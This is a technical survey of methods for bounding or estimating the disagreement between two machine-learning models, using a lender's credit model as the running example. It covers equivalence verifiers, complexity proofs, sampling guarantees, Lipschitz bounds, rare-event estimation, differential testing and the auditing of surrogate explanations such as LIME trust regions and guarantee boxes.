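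The number of pieces can double with each unit. NNEquiv therefore encloses some ReLUs in zonotopes and cuts only if the bound is too loose. On nine benchmarks, this reduced the total time from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. It would have taken 635 seconds if the right amount of cutting had always been set in advance, so better rules for choosing cuts could still help.

On the five-input aircraft networks, NNEquiv took between 85 and 327 seconds to prove ε-equivalence at ε = 0.05. MILPEquiv took 320 seconds in one of the four cases and ran for more than three hours in the other three. On the 64-input digit networks, MILPEquiv was faster in four of five tests.

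Both tools can compare networks with different structures, which ReluDiff cannot. ReluDiff also failed at small values of ε when the second aircraft network was a retrained copy whose weights differed by about 0.48 on average. Teuber and colleagues still recommend ReluDiff for networks that differ only by rounding, because two nearly identical units make NNEquiv cut the region twice in almost the same place.

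NNEquiv also found counterexamples in 890 of 900 regions within two minutes each, while the better version of MILPEquiv found them in 315. However, the researchers had chosen the regions by sampling random inputs until the networks disagreed, then centring a region on each such input, so random sampling had already found a counterexample in all 900. The test shows that NNEquiv is faster than MILPEquiv at this task, but not that the task requires a solver.

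These tools are no longer the fastest. *Revisiting Differential Verification* compared VeryDiff with several earlier equivalence verifiers, including these two, and reported median speedups of more than 10x in eight of nine comparisons for ε-equivalence.

### Semidefinite bounds

*Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (Drummond, Turner and Duncan, 2021) avoids binary variables by describing each activation function with quadratic inequalities. For example, the difference between two ReLUs' outputs has the same sign as the difference between their inputs and is no larger in magnitude.

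In the one-unit pair, the sums differ by 0.1x. If e is the difference between the outputs, this property says that e·(0.1x − e) ≥ 0. It is then enough to notice that

0.01x² − e² = 2·e·(0.1x − e) + (0.1x − e)²

Neither term on the right can be negative, so e² is at most 0.01x². Since |x| is at most 1, the deviation is at most 0.1. This bound is exact and required no splitting.

In larger problems, a computer looks for such a combination by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem whose constraints involve matrices. The matrix has one row for each input, one for each hidden unit in either network, and one more. Digit networks with 64 inputs and 84 hidden units in total need 149 rows.

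The method is sound but incomplete. Its bound must hold for every function that satisfies the inequalities, including functions that are not ReLUs, so it can be too high. Drummond and colleagues used the method mainly to build small networks rather than to check existing ones. Their program chooses the small network's weights to minimize its worst-case error against the large one, and certifies a bound on that error. They describe their results as preliminary.

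### Why no known method is always fast

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in NP are NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If finding a disagreement is NP-complete, then proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Membership in coNP requires a short proof of any disagreement, and their argument left a gap because an input on which the networks disagree might need too many digits to write down. *Revisiting Differential Verification* describes a repair in which the proof lists which units are on and off, and a linear program then finds the input.

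#### From a logic puzzle to one network

The other half of the theorem starts with a logic puzzle called 3SAT. Each clause of the puzzle joins three statements with "or", and the task is to make every clause true at once. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a network can compute the logic directly:

not p = 1 − p
p or q or r = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

For the clauses "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r", setting p = 1, q = 0 and r = 0 makes both clauses give 1, for a total of 2. With p = 1, q = 1 and r = 0, the second clause gives 0 and the total is 1. A further constraint keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network can then reach the full total exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the 3SAT problem, which is NP-complete.

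#### From one network to two

The remaining step turns a question about one network into a question about two. Suppose the lender wants to know whether a network N gives any applicant in the region a score of 0.9 or more. Define

f0(x) = N(x)
f(x) = N(x) + ReLU(N(x) − 0.8)

An applicant with a score of 0.95 produces a deviation of 0.15, and one with a score of 0.85 produces 0.05. The deviation reaches 0.1 exactly when N(x) reaches 0.9, so the two networks are ε-equivalent at ε = 0.1 if and only if no applicant scores 0.9 or more. The full proof, which Kleine Büning's dissertation also gives, extends this construction to any list of linear constraints. A fast method for checking ε-equivalence would therefore give a fast method for the single-network problem, and so for 3SAT.

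*Revisiting Differential Verification* proved that top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete with a similar construction. In a simplified version, f0 always gives two classes the scores 1 and −1, so it chooses the first. The other network gives them the scores 0.9 − N(x) and N(x) − 0.9, so it chooses the second class exactly where N(x) is above 0.9. When N(x) = 0.9, the two classes tie, which does not count as a disagreement. The paper therefore first shows that the single-network problem stays NP-complete when every inequality is strict.

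δ-top-1 equivalence is at least as hard. If f0's scores are 1.1 and −1.1, its confidence is just over 0.9 everywhere, so a threshold of δ = 0.9 excludes no inputs. The paper calls this problem coNP-hard rather than coNP-complete, because confidence involves exponentials and a linear program can no longer check the short proof.

#### What follows from the theorems

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can settle all of these questions in time polynomial in the size of the networks. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

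Under the same assumption, no fast method can always give a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum. If 0.8 is replaced by 0.9 in the definition of f, the maximum deviation is zero exactly when no applicant scores above 0.9. A bound that was always within, for example, 100 times the maximum would have to be zero in that case and positive otherwise, so computing it would answer the hard question. Fast methods such as interval subtraction can still give valid bounds, but nobody can guarantee in advance how loose those bounds will be.

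The theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use artificial networks, so a particular pair of trained networks may be easier to compare. For example, a pair with only 20 unstable units needs at most about a million linear programs per output and direction. But a short running time on one pair is weak evidence that the next will also be fast, as MILPEquiv's results on the aircraft networks show.

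## Estimates from sampling, smoothness and counterexample search

Solvers and differential verification need the weights of both networks. A lender with query-only access does not have them, and the model may be too large for a proof even when the lender has full access. In either case, the lender has to rely on queries. What it can prove from them depends on how it chooses them and on what it already knows about the models.

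### Random sampling

In the first section, 4,603 random applications with no deviation above 0.05 gave the lender a statistical guarantee. That sample size comes from a short calculation. Here ε is the fraction of the region that the lender is willing to leave uncovered, and δ is the chance of error it accepts. (They are not the tolerance and the confidence threshold of earlier sections.)

Suppose the deviation exceeds 0.05 in a fraction ε of the region or more. One random draw misses that part with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and n independent draws all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n. The lender wants this to be no more than δ:

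(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

At ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the right side is 4,602.9, so the lender needs 4,603 draws.

The rule doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the models, so it works for models that no solver can handle. Extra confidence requires fewer additional samples than extra coverage. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises the sample size to 6,905, while lowering ε to 0.0001 instead raises it to 46,050.

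The lender does not have to choose the limit of 0.05 in advance. If the largest deviation in the sample is 0.037, the same guarantee holds for 0.037. But there is no guarantee if the lender discards samples with deviations above the limit and redraws until it gets one without them.

#### What a clean sample can hide

Suppose the two models agree everywhere except in a spike that covers 0.05% of the region. The chance that 1,000 uniform draws all miss the spike is 0.9995^1000, or 61%. Even 4,603 draws miss it 10% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the spike is smaller than the 0.1% that the lender agreed to leave uncovered. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 9,200 draws.

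These figures are the same whether the deviation inside the spike is 0.06 or 1, because the guarantee limits how much of the region is bad but not the size of the deviation there.

A tiny fraction of the region can also contain a wide range of applications. With 20 features, a box that spans half the range of every feature covers less than a millionth of the region. The lender would need about 4.8 million draws to have a 99% chance of landing in that box at least once.

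The lender's customers may land in the spike even if no sampled point did. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n future queries exceeds a threshold as 1 − p^n, where p is the probability that a single query stays below it. If applicants arrive at random from the same region, the chance that at least one of the next 10,000 lands in the spike is 99.3%.

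To estimate the maximum itself, the lender would need to know how much of the region has disagreement close to that maximum. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) sample the region around an explanation. They show that Q uniform queries all miss the near-worst inputs with probability at most e^(−Q·F), where F is the fraction of the region that those inputs occupy. F is unknown for an arbitrary model.

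An engineer may still want a limit on the fraction of inputs that break a tolerance. Li, Song and Li (2026) point out in *SimCert* that one compressed network may break it on 0.5% of inputs and another on 10%, yet both would fail a pass-or-fail check. Their tool uses the networks' weights to prove a lower bound on the fraction of the region that stays within the tolerance. This bound can be loose. In the paper's one-feature example, the method certifies 23.6% of the inputs, while simple arithmetic on the same starting limits gives 77.8%.

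### Smoothness and grids

To turn queries into an upper bound, the lender needs a limit on how fast the difference between the models can change. Let g(x) = f(x) − f0(x). A Lipschitz constant L for g is a number that satisfies

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y in the region. Here the distance ‖x − y‖ is the largest change in any one feature. If every input in the region lies within a distance r of some input that the lender has queried, then

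maximum deviation ≤ largest deviation at a queried input + L·r

This is a certified upper bound, and the slack L·r is the price of not querying everything.

The two small networks from the first section, one of which lacks a ReLU, show how it works. On the unit square, they differ by 2·max(0, 2·x1 − x2 − 1). If each input changes by 0.05, the difference changes by at most 2·(0.10 + 0.05) = 0.3, so L = 6. Divide the square into 100 equal cells and query the centre of each. No point is more than 0.05 from a centre, and the largest deviation at any centre is 1.7, at x1 = 0.95, x2 = 0.05. The maximum therefore lies between 1.7 and 2.0. (It is 2.)

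The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose L = 2 and the lender accepts a slack of 0.1 on the unit cube. Then r must be 0.05, which takes 10 points per axis, or 10^5 queries for five features and 10^20 for twenty. At a billion queries per second, the twenty-feature grid would take about 3,000 years.

#### Where the constant comes from

For a linear model, the Lipschitz constant L is the sum of the absolute weights. A decision tree has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps at every threshold, but the output is constant inside each leaf. A lender that can read the tree can therefore build a separate grid for each leaf.

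For a ReLU network, L is the largest sum of absolute slopes anywhere in the region, and finding it is another hard maximization problem. Computing a constant for each layer and multiplying the constants is quicker, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that this often gives a very loose bound. In the small network with both ReLUs, each layer has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but the true value on the square is 5. The gap usually grows with more layers.

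Comparing two models loosens the bound further. The sum of their Lipschitz constants is always a valid constant for their difference, but it ignores any variation that cancels when one model is subtracted from the other. For the small networks, the sum is 9 + 9 = 18, three times the true value of 6, and using it raises the grid bound from 2.0 to 2.6.

Calculating L this way requires the weights. With query-only access, the lender has to trust the vendor's figure or estimate L from queries, and too low an estimate can make the upper bound false. Suppose the lender compares many pairs of similar applications and never sees a slope above 2, but the slope reaches 20 in a small part of the region. On the grid with r = 0.05, the deviation could be 0 at every queried point and rise to 1 between them, while the lender reports an upper bound of 0.1. Narrow spikes have steep sides, so the sample is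 most likely to miss the slopes that matter most for the bound.

### Extreme-value estimates

Weng and colleagues tried to improve such estimates with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Their method, CLEVER, applies to one network near one image. If the network scores its chosen class m higher than a rival class, and this gap changes at a rate of at most L as the image changes, then no change to the image smaller than m/L can make the rival score higher.

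To estimate L, CLEVER computes the slope of the lead at 1,024 random points around the image and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit, to the 500 results. The fitted upper limit is the estimate of L. It can be larger than every sampled slope, which makes it more cautious than using the largest slope seen.

If an attack changes the class with an alteration smaller than m/L, the estimate was wrong. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with two attacks on three large image classifiers. The attacks revealed wrong estimates on at most 4% of the images in any test for two of the networks, but on up to 25% for the third, Inception-v3. They report that the errors were fairly small. But the attacks may not have found the smallest alteration that works, so the true error rates could be higher. The fitted curves passed a standard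 goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images, so a good fit does not guarantee a correct estimate.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a rounding step in front of an ordinary network, which turns its output into a staircase. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which a random sample will almost never hit, so CLEVER treats a fragile network as constant. The same problem occurs if steep ramps replace the jumps, giving the function a finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow also points out that a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

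Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for designers who have access to the network's internals. A designer who knows about the rounding step can compute the slopes as if it were absent. When the researchers did this for a large network, using images with coarser colours or compressed images as input, the scores fell slightly instead of rising.

That answers the objection when the designer knows about the staircase, but it does not help a lender who can only query the model, and the estimate is still not a bound. The staircase problem matters in practice because engineers often want to compare a network with a version whose numbers they have rounded. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still presents CLEVER as a way to estimate the constant.

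#### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Extreme value theory can also extrapolate directly from the sampled results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to the worst of many queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score. For many distributions, the high-score end of such a plot is nearly straight, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

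One method used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the ten highest, gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

A lender could extrapolate its largest deviations in a similar way. The result would be useful for planning, but it would be a forecast for the next 90,000 applications rather than a bound for the region. If the sample missed an isolated spike, the forecast would miss it too, because the ten largest deviations in the sample would contain no information about it.

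### Adaptive search

A grid places queries as densely where the models agree as where they differ. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next query. If the lender knows L, it can search adaptively and still get a certified bound.

For the same small networks, with L = 6, four queries at the centres of the four quarters of the square give a largest deviation of 0.5, in the quarter with high x1 and low x2. The slack is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the maximum is at most 2.0 in that quarter and at most 1.5 in the others. The search splits that quarter into four parts, queries each one, and keeps repeating this with the most promising part. After 16 queries, it has a witness of 1.81 and an upper bound of 2.0, a better bracket than the grid gave with 100 queries. It never has to return to the other three quarters, because the witness exceeds their upper bound of 1.5.

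Wei and colleagues studied what such searches can promise when the lender knows less. They use results on multi-armed bandits, the problem of dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. The bounds concern the gap between the true maximum and the best value found after q queries. If both models are black boxes and the difference is reasonably smooth near its maximum, the gap is at most on the order of

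(ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2))

v measures how much of the region has values close to the maximum. If the difference falls steadily from a single peak, v can be zero, and halving the gap then takes a little more than four times as many queries. If large areas are almost as high as the peak, v is larger and the search is slower.

If both models split into known pieces, and the difference is smooth within each piece, the gap is at most on the order of

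(π / q)^(β/(d + 2β))

Here π is the number of pieces formed by overlapping the two models' pieces, d is the number of features, and β describes the type of smoothness, with β = 1 for an ordinary Lipschitz constant. Knowing the pieces helps because the search doesn't have to find the jumps. Wei and colleagues count this as an advantage of interpretable models, though it disappears if either model is a black box.

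The second bound is still weak when there are many features. With β = 1, halving it takes 128 times as many queries for five features and about 4 million times as many for twenty. Halving the slack of a plain grid takes 32 times as many for five features and about a million times as many for twenty. The bandit bound is worse than the grid's partly because it allows for models with random outputs, which need repeated queries.

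Both formulas describe how quickly the search improves as the lender makes more queries, but neither gives an upper bound on the deviation. Both omit a constant factor that depends on possibly unknown properties of the models, and v is usually unknown too. If the largest deviation found so far is 0.31, the lender cannot tell from the formulas whether the maximum is 0.32 or 0.9.

### Splitting rare events into stages

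Plain sampling is hopeless for estimating a fraction as small as one in a billion. A method called multilevel splitting can reach such fractions in stages. Suppose the lender wants to know how much of the region has a deviation above 0.5:

1. It draws 10,000 random applications and finds the level that a tenth of them exceed, such as 0.08.
2. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
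3. It changes each copy in many small random steps, and rejects any step that takes the deviation below 0.08.
4. It finds the level that a tenth of the new applications exceed, such as 0.15, and repeats the process.

If the level reaches 0.5 after six rounds, the estimated fraction is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The inputs that survive the last round are witnesses to disagreement at that level. The method only needs to query the models, but they must return scores, because "same" or "different" answers provide no intermediate levels.

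In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied splitting to neural networks. They tested it on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties were false. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and found none for eight of them. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the estimates from splitting agreed with those from plain sampling.

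If the deviation never exceeds 0.5, the levels keep rising without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore have the program stop and return zero when its estimate falls below a chosen threshold. In one experiment the threshold was e^−250, or about 10^−109.

A result of zero does not prove that the true fraction is below the threshold. The survivors can only explore from their starting points, so they gather on the slopes that the first sample happened to hit. No slope leads to a narrow spike on flat ground, so the survivors may all climb a low hill somewhere else. The estimates are guaranteed to be correct on average only if the random steps explore each level perfectly, which real programs can only approximate. The car network had six inputs, which makes exploration fairly easy. Webb and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit situations with an effective adversary, who can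 look for inputs that random draws would almost never produce.

#### Language models

Text is harder to explore in small steps, because changing one word can have a large effect. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate how often a small language model produces a given rare word. One searches for inputs that produce the word, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. The search was more accurate, and both were better than plain sampling.

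Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, where such searches often find nothing and return zero. Their method applies splitting to the model's internal values, which can change smoothly. It was more accurate than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, the earlier method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

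To work with internal values, the assessor needs white-box access and has to fit a distribution to the values that real text produces. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their guarantee holds only as far as this fit is accurate. Unlike Webb and colleagues' version, the method does not supply witnesses, because there may be no text that produces a given set of internal values.

### Searching for counterexamples

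An assessor who only wants a witness can search for the largest disagreement directly, without statistical estimates. With white-box access, the usual method is gradient ascent, which starts at some input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the difference between the outputs fastest, while staying within the region. With query-only access, the assessor can estimate this direction by changing one feature at a time, which takes about one query per feature for each step.

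For the small networks, a search that starts at x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.1, where the deviation is 0.2, climbs to the maximum of 2 in the corner. A search that starts at x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.5 does not move, because the networks agree there and the slope is zero. The same happens in three quarters of the square, so the assessor has to try several starting points.

Differential testing, a related approach from software engineering, runs two programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and looks for differences. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DFLARE, a tool that compares a network with a compressed copy. It relies only on queries because compressed networks often run on phones that do not expose the network's internals, and rounding the weights to integers leaves no usable gradient.

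DFLARE starts with an image on which the two networks agree and changes it a little at a time. It favours changes that increase the difference between the outputs or produce a pattern of outputs it has not seen before, and it learns which kinds of change work best. An earlier tool, DiffChaser, evolves a pool of altered images in each round. It also favours images on which either network has low confidence, but low confidence is a poorer guide to where the two differ.

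Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE and DiffChaser on 21 pairs of networks. DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, using about 25 queries on average. DiffChaser needed more than 3,600, and its success rate fell to around 20% on the largest dataset. In three pairs that DiffChaser's developers had used, the networks disagreed on at most 0.62% of the ordinary test images. Two networks can therefore agree on nearly all of a test set and still disagree after a few small changes to almost any image. However, the altered images may look unlike any that the networks will process in use, and two networks can choose different classes even when their scores differ only slightly.

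Accuracy figures can miss disagreements even within the test set. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. The typical share of test items on which the result changed was about five times the typical change in accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers largely cancelled out.

Targeted searches also work on language models. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a model that differed only in the number format used for calculations. They searched for prompts that one copy refuses and the other answers. The search succeeded in 84% of cases on average for two common 16-bit formats, and in 99.5% for a 16-bit and an 8-bit integer format. Because the search constructs prompts to produce this disagreement, these rates do not show how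 often ordinary users would see a difference.

A search that finds nothing does not prove an upper bound on the maximum disagreement. It also gives the lender no statistical guarantee, because the zero-failure rule requires independent random draws and each query in a search depends on the last. A well-designed search is still more likely to find a problem than the same number of random draws. A lender with a limited budget should therefore draw its random sample first, record the result, and then start searches from the sampled applications with the largest deviations.

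## Auditing surrogate explanations

A lender that cannot analyse its new model may fit a surrogate to it and let loan officers read the surrogate instead. An auditor then has to find out where the surrogate and the model disagree.

The best-known method, LIME, explains one decision at a time. It makes thousands of altered copies of an application, gets the model's score for each copy, and fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They might show that extra income raises this applicant's score while extra debt lowers it. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a recipe shared by many methods, which differ mainly in how they draw and weight the copies.

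These choices can change the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues, for example, explained the same decision using neighbourhoods of different sizes. One feature had a positive weight in the largest neighbourhood and a negative weight in the smaller ones. As the neighbourhood shrank, the surrogate became more accurate but applied to fewer inputs.

Researchers usually report fidelity as an average. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures how much of the variation in the model's outputs the surrogate reproduces across altered copies of an input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that surrogates made of several linear pieces had 32% lower root-mean-square error than earlier methods. Neither figure bounds the error at any single input.

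A high-fidelity surrogate can also leave out what the lender most wants to understand. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched a neural network but missed what made it better than simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the data less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Using a surrogate to bound the deviation

In principle, a surrogate s could help the lender bound the deviation of its model f from the scorecard f0. If D is the absolute difference, it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third number is never shorter than the direct route. At every input, therefore,

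D(f(x), f0(x)) ≤ D(f(x), s(x)) + D(s(x), f0(x))

Taking the largest value of each term over the region gives

max D(f, f0) ≤ max D(f, s) + max D(s, f0)

If the surrogate is never more than 0.10 from the model and never more than 0.25 from the scorecard, the model is never more than 0.35 from the scorecard. Adding the bounds in this way does not work for every deviation measure. For outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the squared difference between the first and last is 0.36, but the squared differences between consecutive outputs add up to only 0.18.

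The last term is easy to compute if the surrogate and the reference are both small trees, or both additive models with outputs measured in log-odds. The maximum of D(f, s) is harder because it still contains the complex model, and it requires a bound on the surrogate's worst error. In 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that provided such a bound, and they warned that finding one might be no easier than the original problem. For example, a program that can compare a forest with a surrogate tree can usually compare the forest with a reference tree too. A surrogate is more useful if the lender has many references, because the lender needs to bound the surrogate's error only once.

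Wei and colleagues suggested fitting the surrogate by quantile regression, which targets a high percentile instead of minimizing the average error. They left open whether this would give even an approximate guarantee.

A surrogate that matches the model everywhere would reduce the hard term to zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes an algorithm that turns a tree ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical predictions. Finding this tree is NP-hard, and it may still be too large for anyone to read.

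Even without a bound, a surrogate can help the lender choose where to query the model. Suppose the surrogate and the scorecard differ by 0.6 at some application. By the triangle inequality, the model must differ from at least one of them by 0.3 or more. A single query there will reveal a large deviation from the scorecard, a serious error in the surrogate, or both.

### Trust regions

Two papers from 2024 address the narrower question of how far from the explained input the explanation holds. Dhurandhar and colleagues define fidelity as 1 − |f(x) − s(x)| and look for the largest cube around the input, called a trust region, in which fidelity stays above a threshold. In their main experiments the threshold was 0.75, so the surrogate could differ from the model by up to 0.25.

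The program tests cubes of different sizes. If it finds no violation in a cube, it tries a larger one, and if it finds one, it tries a size between the failed cube and the last that passed. It does not spend further queries on the part that has already passed. There are three strategies for choosing queries:

- **Uniform** sampling spreads the queries at random over the region.
- **Uniform incremental** sampling picks a few random centres and queries inputs around each. It then repeats this with twice as many centres and half as many queries per centre.
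- **Adaptive incremental** sampling also starts with random centres, but repeatedly drops the half that look least likely to lead to a violation. It spends its remaining queries around the others.

The guarantee for uniform sampling depends on what fraction of the cube has fidelity close to the minimum. For the other two strategies, it depends on what fraction of the inputs drawn around a good centre have such low fidelity. Nobody knows these fractions in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate them from the sample. The estimate also requires the true minimum fidelity, which is unknown, so they substitute either the lowest value they observed or the threshold. The threshold is a cautious substitute only if the cube meets it, which is what the lender wants to establish.

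If the lender knows a limit L on how fast the model's output can change, it can certify a small region without any queries. Suppose the surrogate is linear and exact at the explained input. Then its error stays within a tolerance t at every input within a distance of

t / (L + ‖a‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of the surrogate's vector of weights. With t = 0.25, L = 3 and ‖a‖ = 2, this distance is 0.05. The program can then begin its search from there.

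#### Tests with a known answer

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tested the strategies on an artificial model that is linear around the explained input. The surrogate had three quarters of the model's slope, so its error was a quarter of the absolute value of the summed feature changes. The error grows fastest when all the features rise or fall together and is zero when their changes cancel out. With d features, the largest valid cube extends 1/d from the centre in each feature, which is 0.1 for ten features and 0.0001 for 10,000.

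With ten features and 10,000 queries per cube, uniform and adaptive sampling both gave 0.1. The uniform incremental strategy gave an average of 0.117, which is too large. In a cube of that size, the violations lie only in two opposite corners, which make up about one part in 44 million of the volume, so random queries will almost certainly miss them.

With 1,000 features and 10,000 queries per cube, the strategies took 0.6 to 14 seconds, while a general-purpose optimizer took 289 seconds. Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend uniform sampling for up to a few hundred features, uniform incremental for about a thousand, and adaptive incremental for tens of thousands.

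#### Trust regions on real data

The paper also compared LIME with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The data included images, medical records and credit applications with 23 features. SHAP typically matched the model exactly at the explained input, but LIME's trust regions were usually much wider. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at the applicant's data but stayed above 0.75 over a wider region than SHAP's. For another, LIME's fidelity was already below 0.75 at the applicant's data, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

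A wide trust region lets a lender reuse an explanation for similar applicants. On the credit data, this saved about 80% of the queries that LIME would have needed to explain every applicant separately. However, Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an applicant as covered if the most important 60% of the features fell inside the region. The other features could fall outside it, where the guarantee does not apply. Measured fidelity for these applicants mostly stayed above 0.75, but this result comes from one dataset.

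Explanations were also somewhat more stable inside the regions. New explanations for applicants inside a region shared an average of 85% of their five most important features with the original explanation, compared with 77% for applicants outside.

### Guarantee boxes

A cube has to stop growing in every direction as soon as one feature causes a violation. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) instead use boxes, which can be long in some features and short in others. They call the surrogate faithful at an input if its output is within a tolerance ε of the model's. They also allow some errors, looking for a large box in which the surrogate is faithful in, for example, at least 99% of the volume.

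Under the zero-failure rule, one box passes with 99% confidence if the surrogate is faithful at all 459 random points. But the search tests many boxes, and each test is another chance for a bad box to pass. Havasi and colleagues therefore divide the 1% chance of error among all the tests, giving later tests smaller shares. Their formula requires about 507 points for the first test and about 1,340 for the hundredth.

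#### Why the largest box is hard to find

Checking a box takes far fewer queries than finding the largest one. Havasi and colleagues construct a family of cases in which the surrogate is faithful in slightly different places, so each case has a different largest box. Each query can rule out at most one case. There is one case for every way to choose half of the features, which gives 184,756 cases for 20 features. Finding the right one takes about 92,000 queries on average, and with 30 features it takes about 78 million. In the worst case, then, no method can guarantee a box within a fixed factor of the largest one without a huge number of queries.

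Their own algorithm looks for a large box, not necessarily the largest. It first varies one feature at a time, holding the others at the applicant's values, to find a range in which the surrogate is faithful. It then combines these ranges, adding features gradually. At each step, it samples points, looks for a large box that contains none of the unfaithful ones, and tests that box on new points. The new points are essential because the algorithm chose the box to exclude the failures it had already found. If it finds another failure, it adjusts the box and tests again.

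#### How the boxes performed

Havasi and colleagues explained random forests on five tables with between four and 30 features. Their boxes were larger on average than those from a greedy method, which expands a small box one side at a time, and larger than balls around the explained input. In a separate test on artificial data with ten features, they measured what share of the explained point's own cluster each region contained. For linear surrogates, the results were:

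| Method | Share of cluster | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5% | 63,000 |
| Greedy box | 13.6% | 516,000 |
| Havasi and colleagues' box | 53.1% | 54,000 |

This is still expensive, since LIME uses 5,000 queries by default to produce an explanation in the first place.

They also tested whether a box can expose a misleading explanation. They built linear surrogates that gave no weight to one feature, then compared each surrogate with two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five tables, the boxes were much longer along that feature when the model also ignored it.

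One box on the Boston data was short although the explanation was right, because the algorithm doesn't always find the largest box. A long box around a false explanation is much less likely, since it would have to pass the statistical test. But the researchers made the task fairly easy by choosing an influential feature in each table and keeping only points where the surrogate was wrong about the second model over most of that feature's range.

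#### What the lender can conclude

If the surrogate is within 0.10 of the model in 99% of a guarantee box's volume, and within 0.25 of the scorecard everywhere in the box, then by the triangle inequality the model is within 0.35 of the scorecard in at least 99% of the box. This does not bound the worst-case disagreement, because the surrogate can differ from the model by any amount in the remaining 1%.

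The lender could get the same kind of result without a surrogate by comparing the model and the scorecard directly at 459 random points in the box. The main use of a guarantee box is therefore to tell loan officers where they can rely on the explanation. Even then, a surrogate that is right on 99% of the box's volume may be wrong for more than 1% of the applicants, because they may be concentrated in the part where it is wrong.

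### Guarantees for whole models

Some surrogates are meant to explain a whole model instead of one decision. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) extract a decision tree from a model's answers with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee of fidelity. With a stated confidence, the tree disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the same source as the sample.

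A program that builds a tree from a sample can fit that sample by luck. The sample therefore has to be large enough to rule out every bad tree the program could have chosen. If |H| is the number of possible trees, k is the number of mistakes allowed on the sample and δ is the accepted chance of error, Ozaki and colleagues require a sample of size

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

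At ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this gives 124 examples for a tree with three tests and no mistakes, and 546 for a tree with 18 tests and up to 15 mistakes. Checking a finished tree on fresh examples would take far fewer. By the zero-failure rule, 11 in a row without a mistake would support the same guarantee.

They applied the method to four language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about people with different birth dates, locations and occupations. The trees showed that the models associated occupations with gender, most often nurses with women. But the guarantee allows a tree to disagree with the model on up to 20% of sentences. The template can produce only 360 different sentences, so the researchers could have checked each tree on all of them and measured its fidelity exactly.

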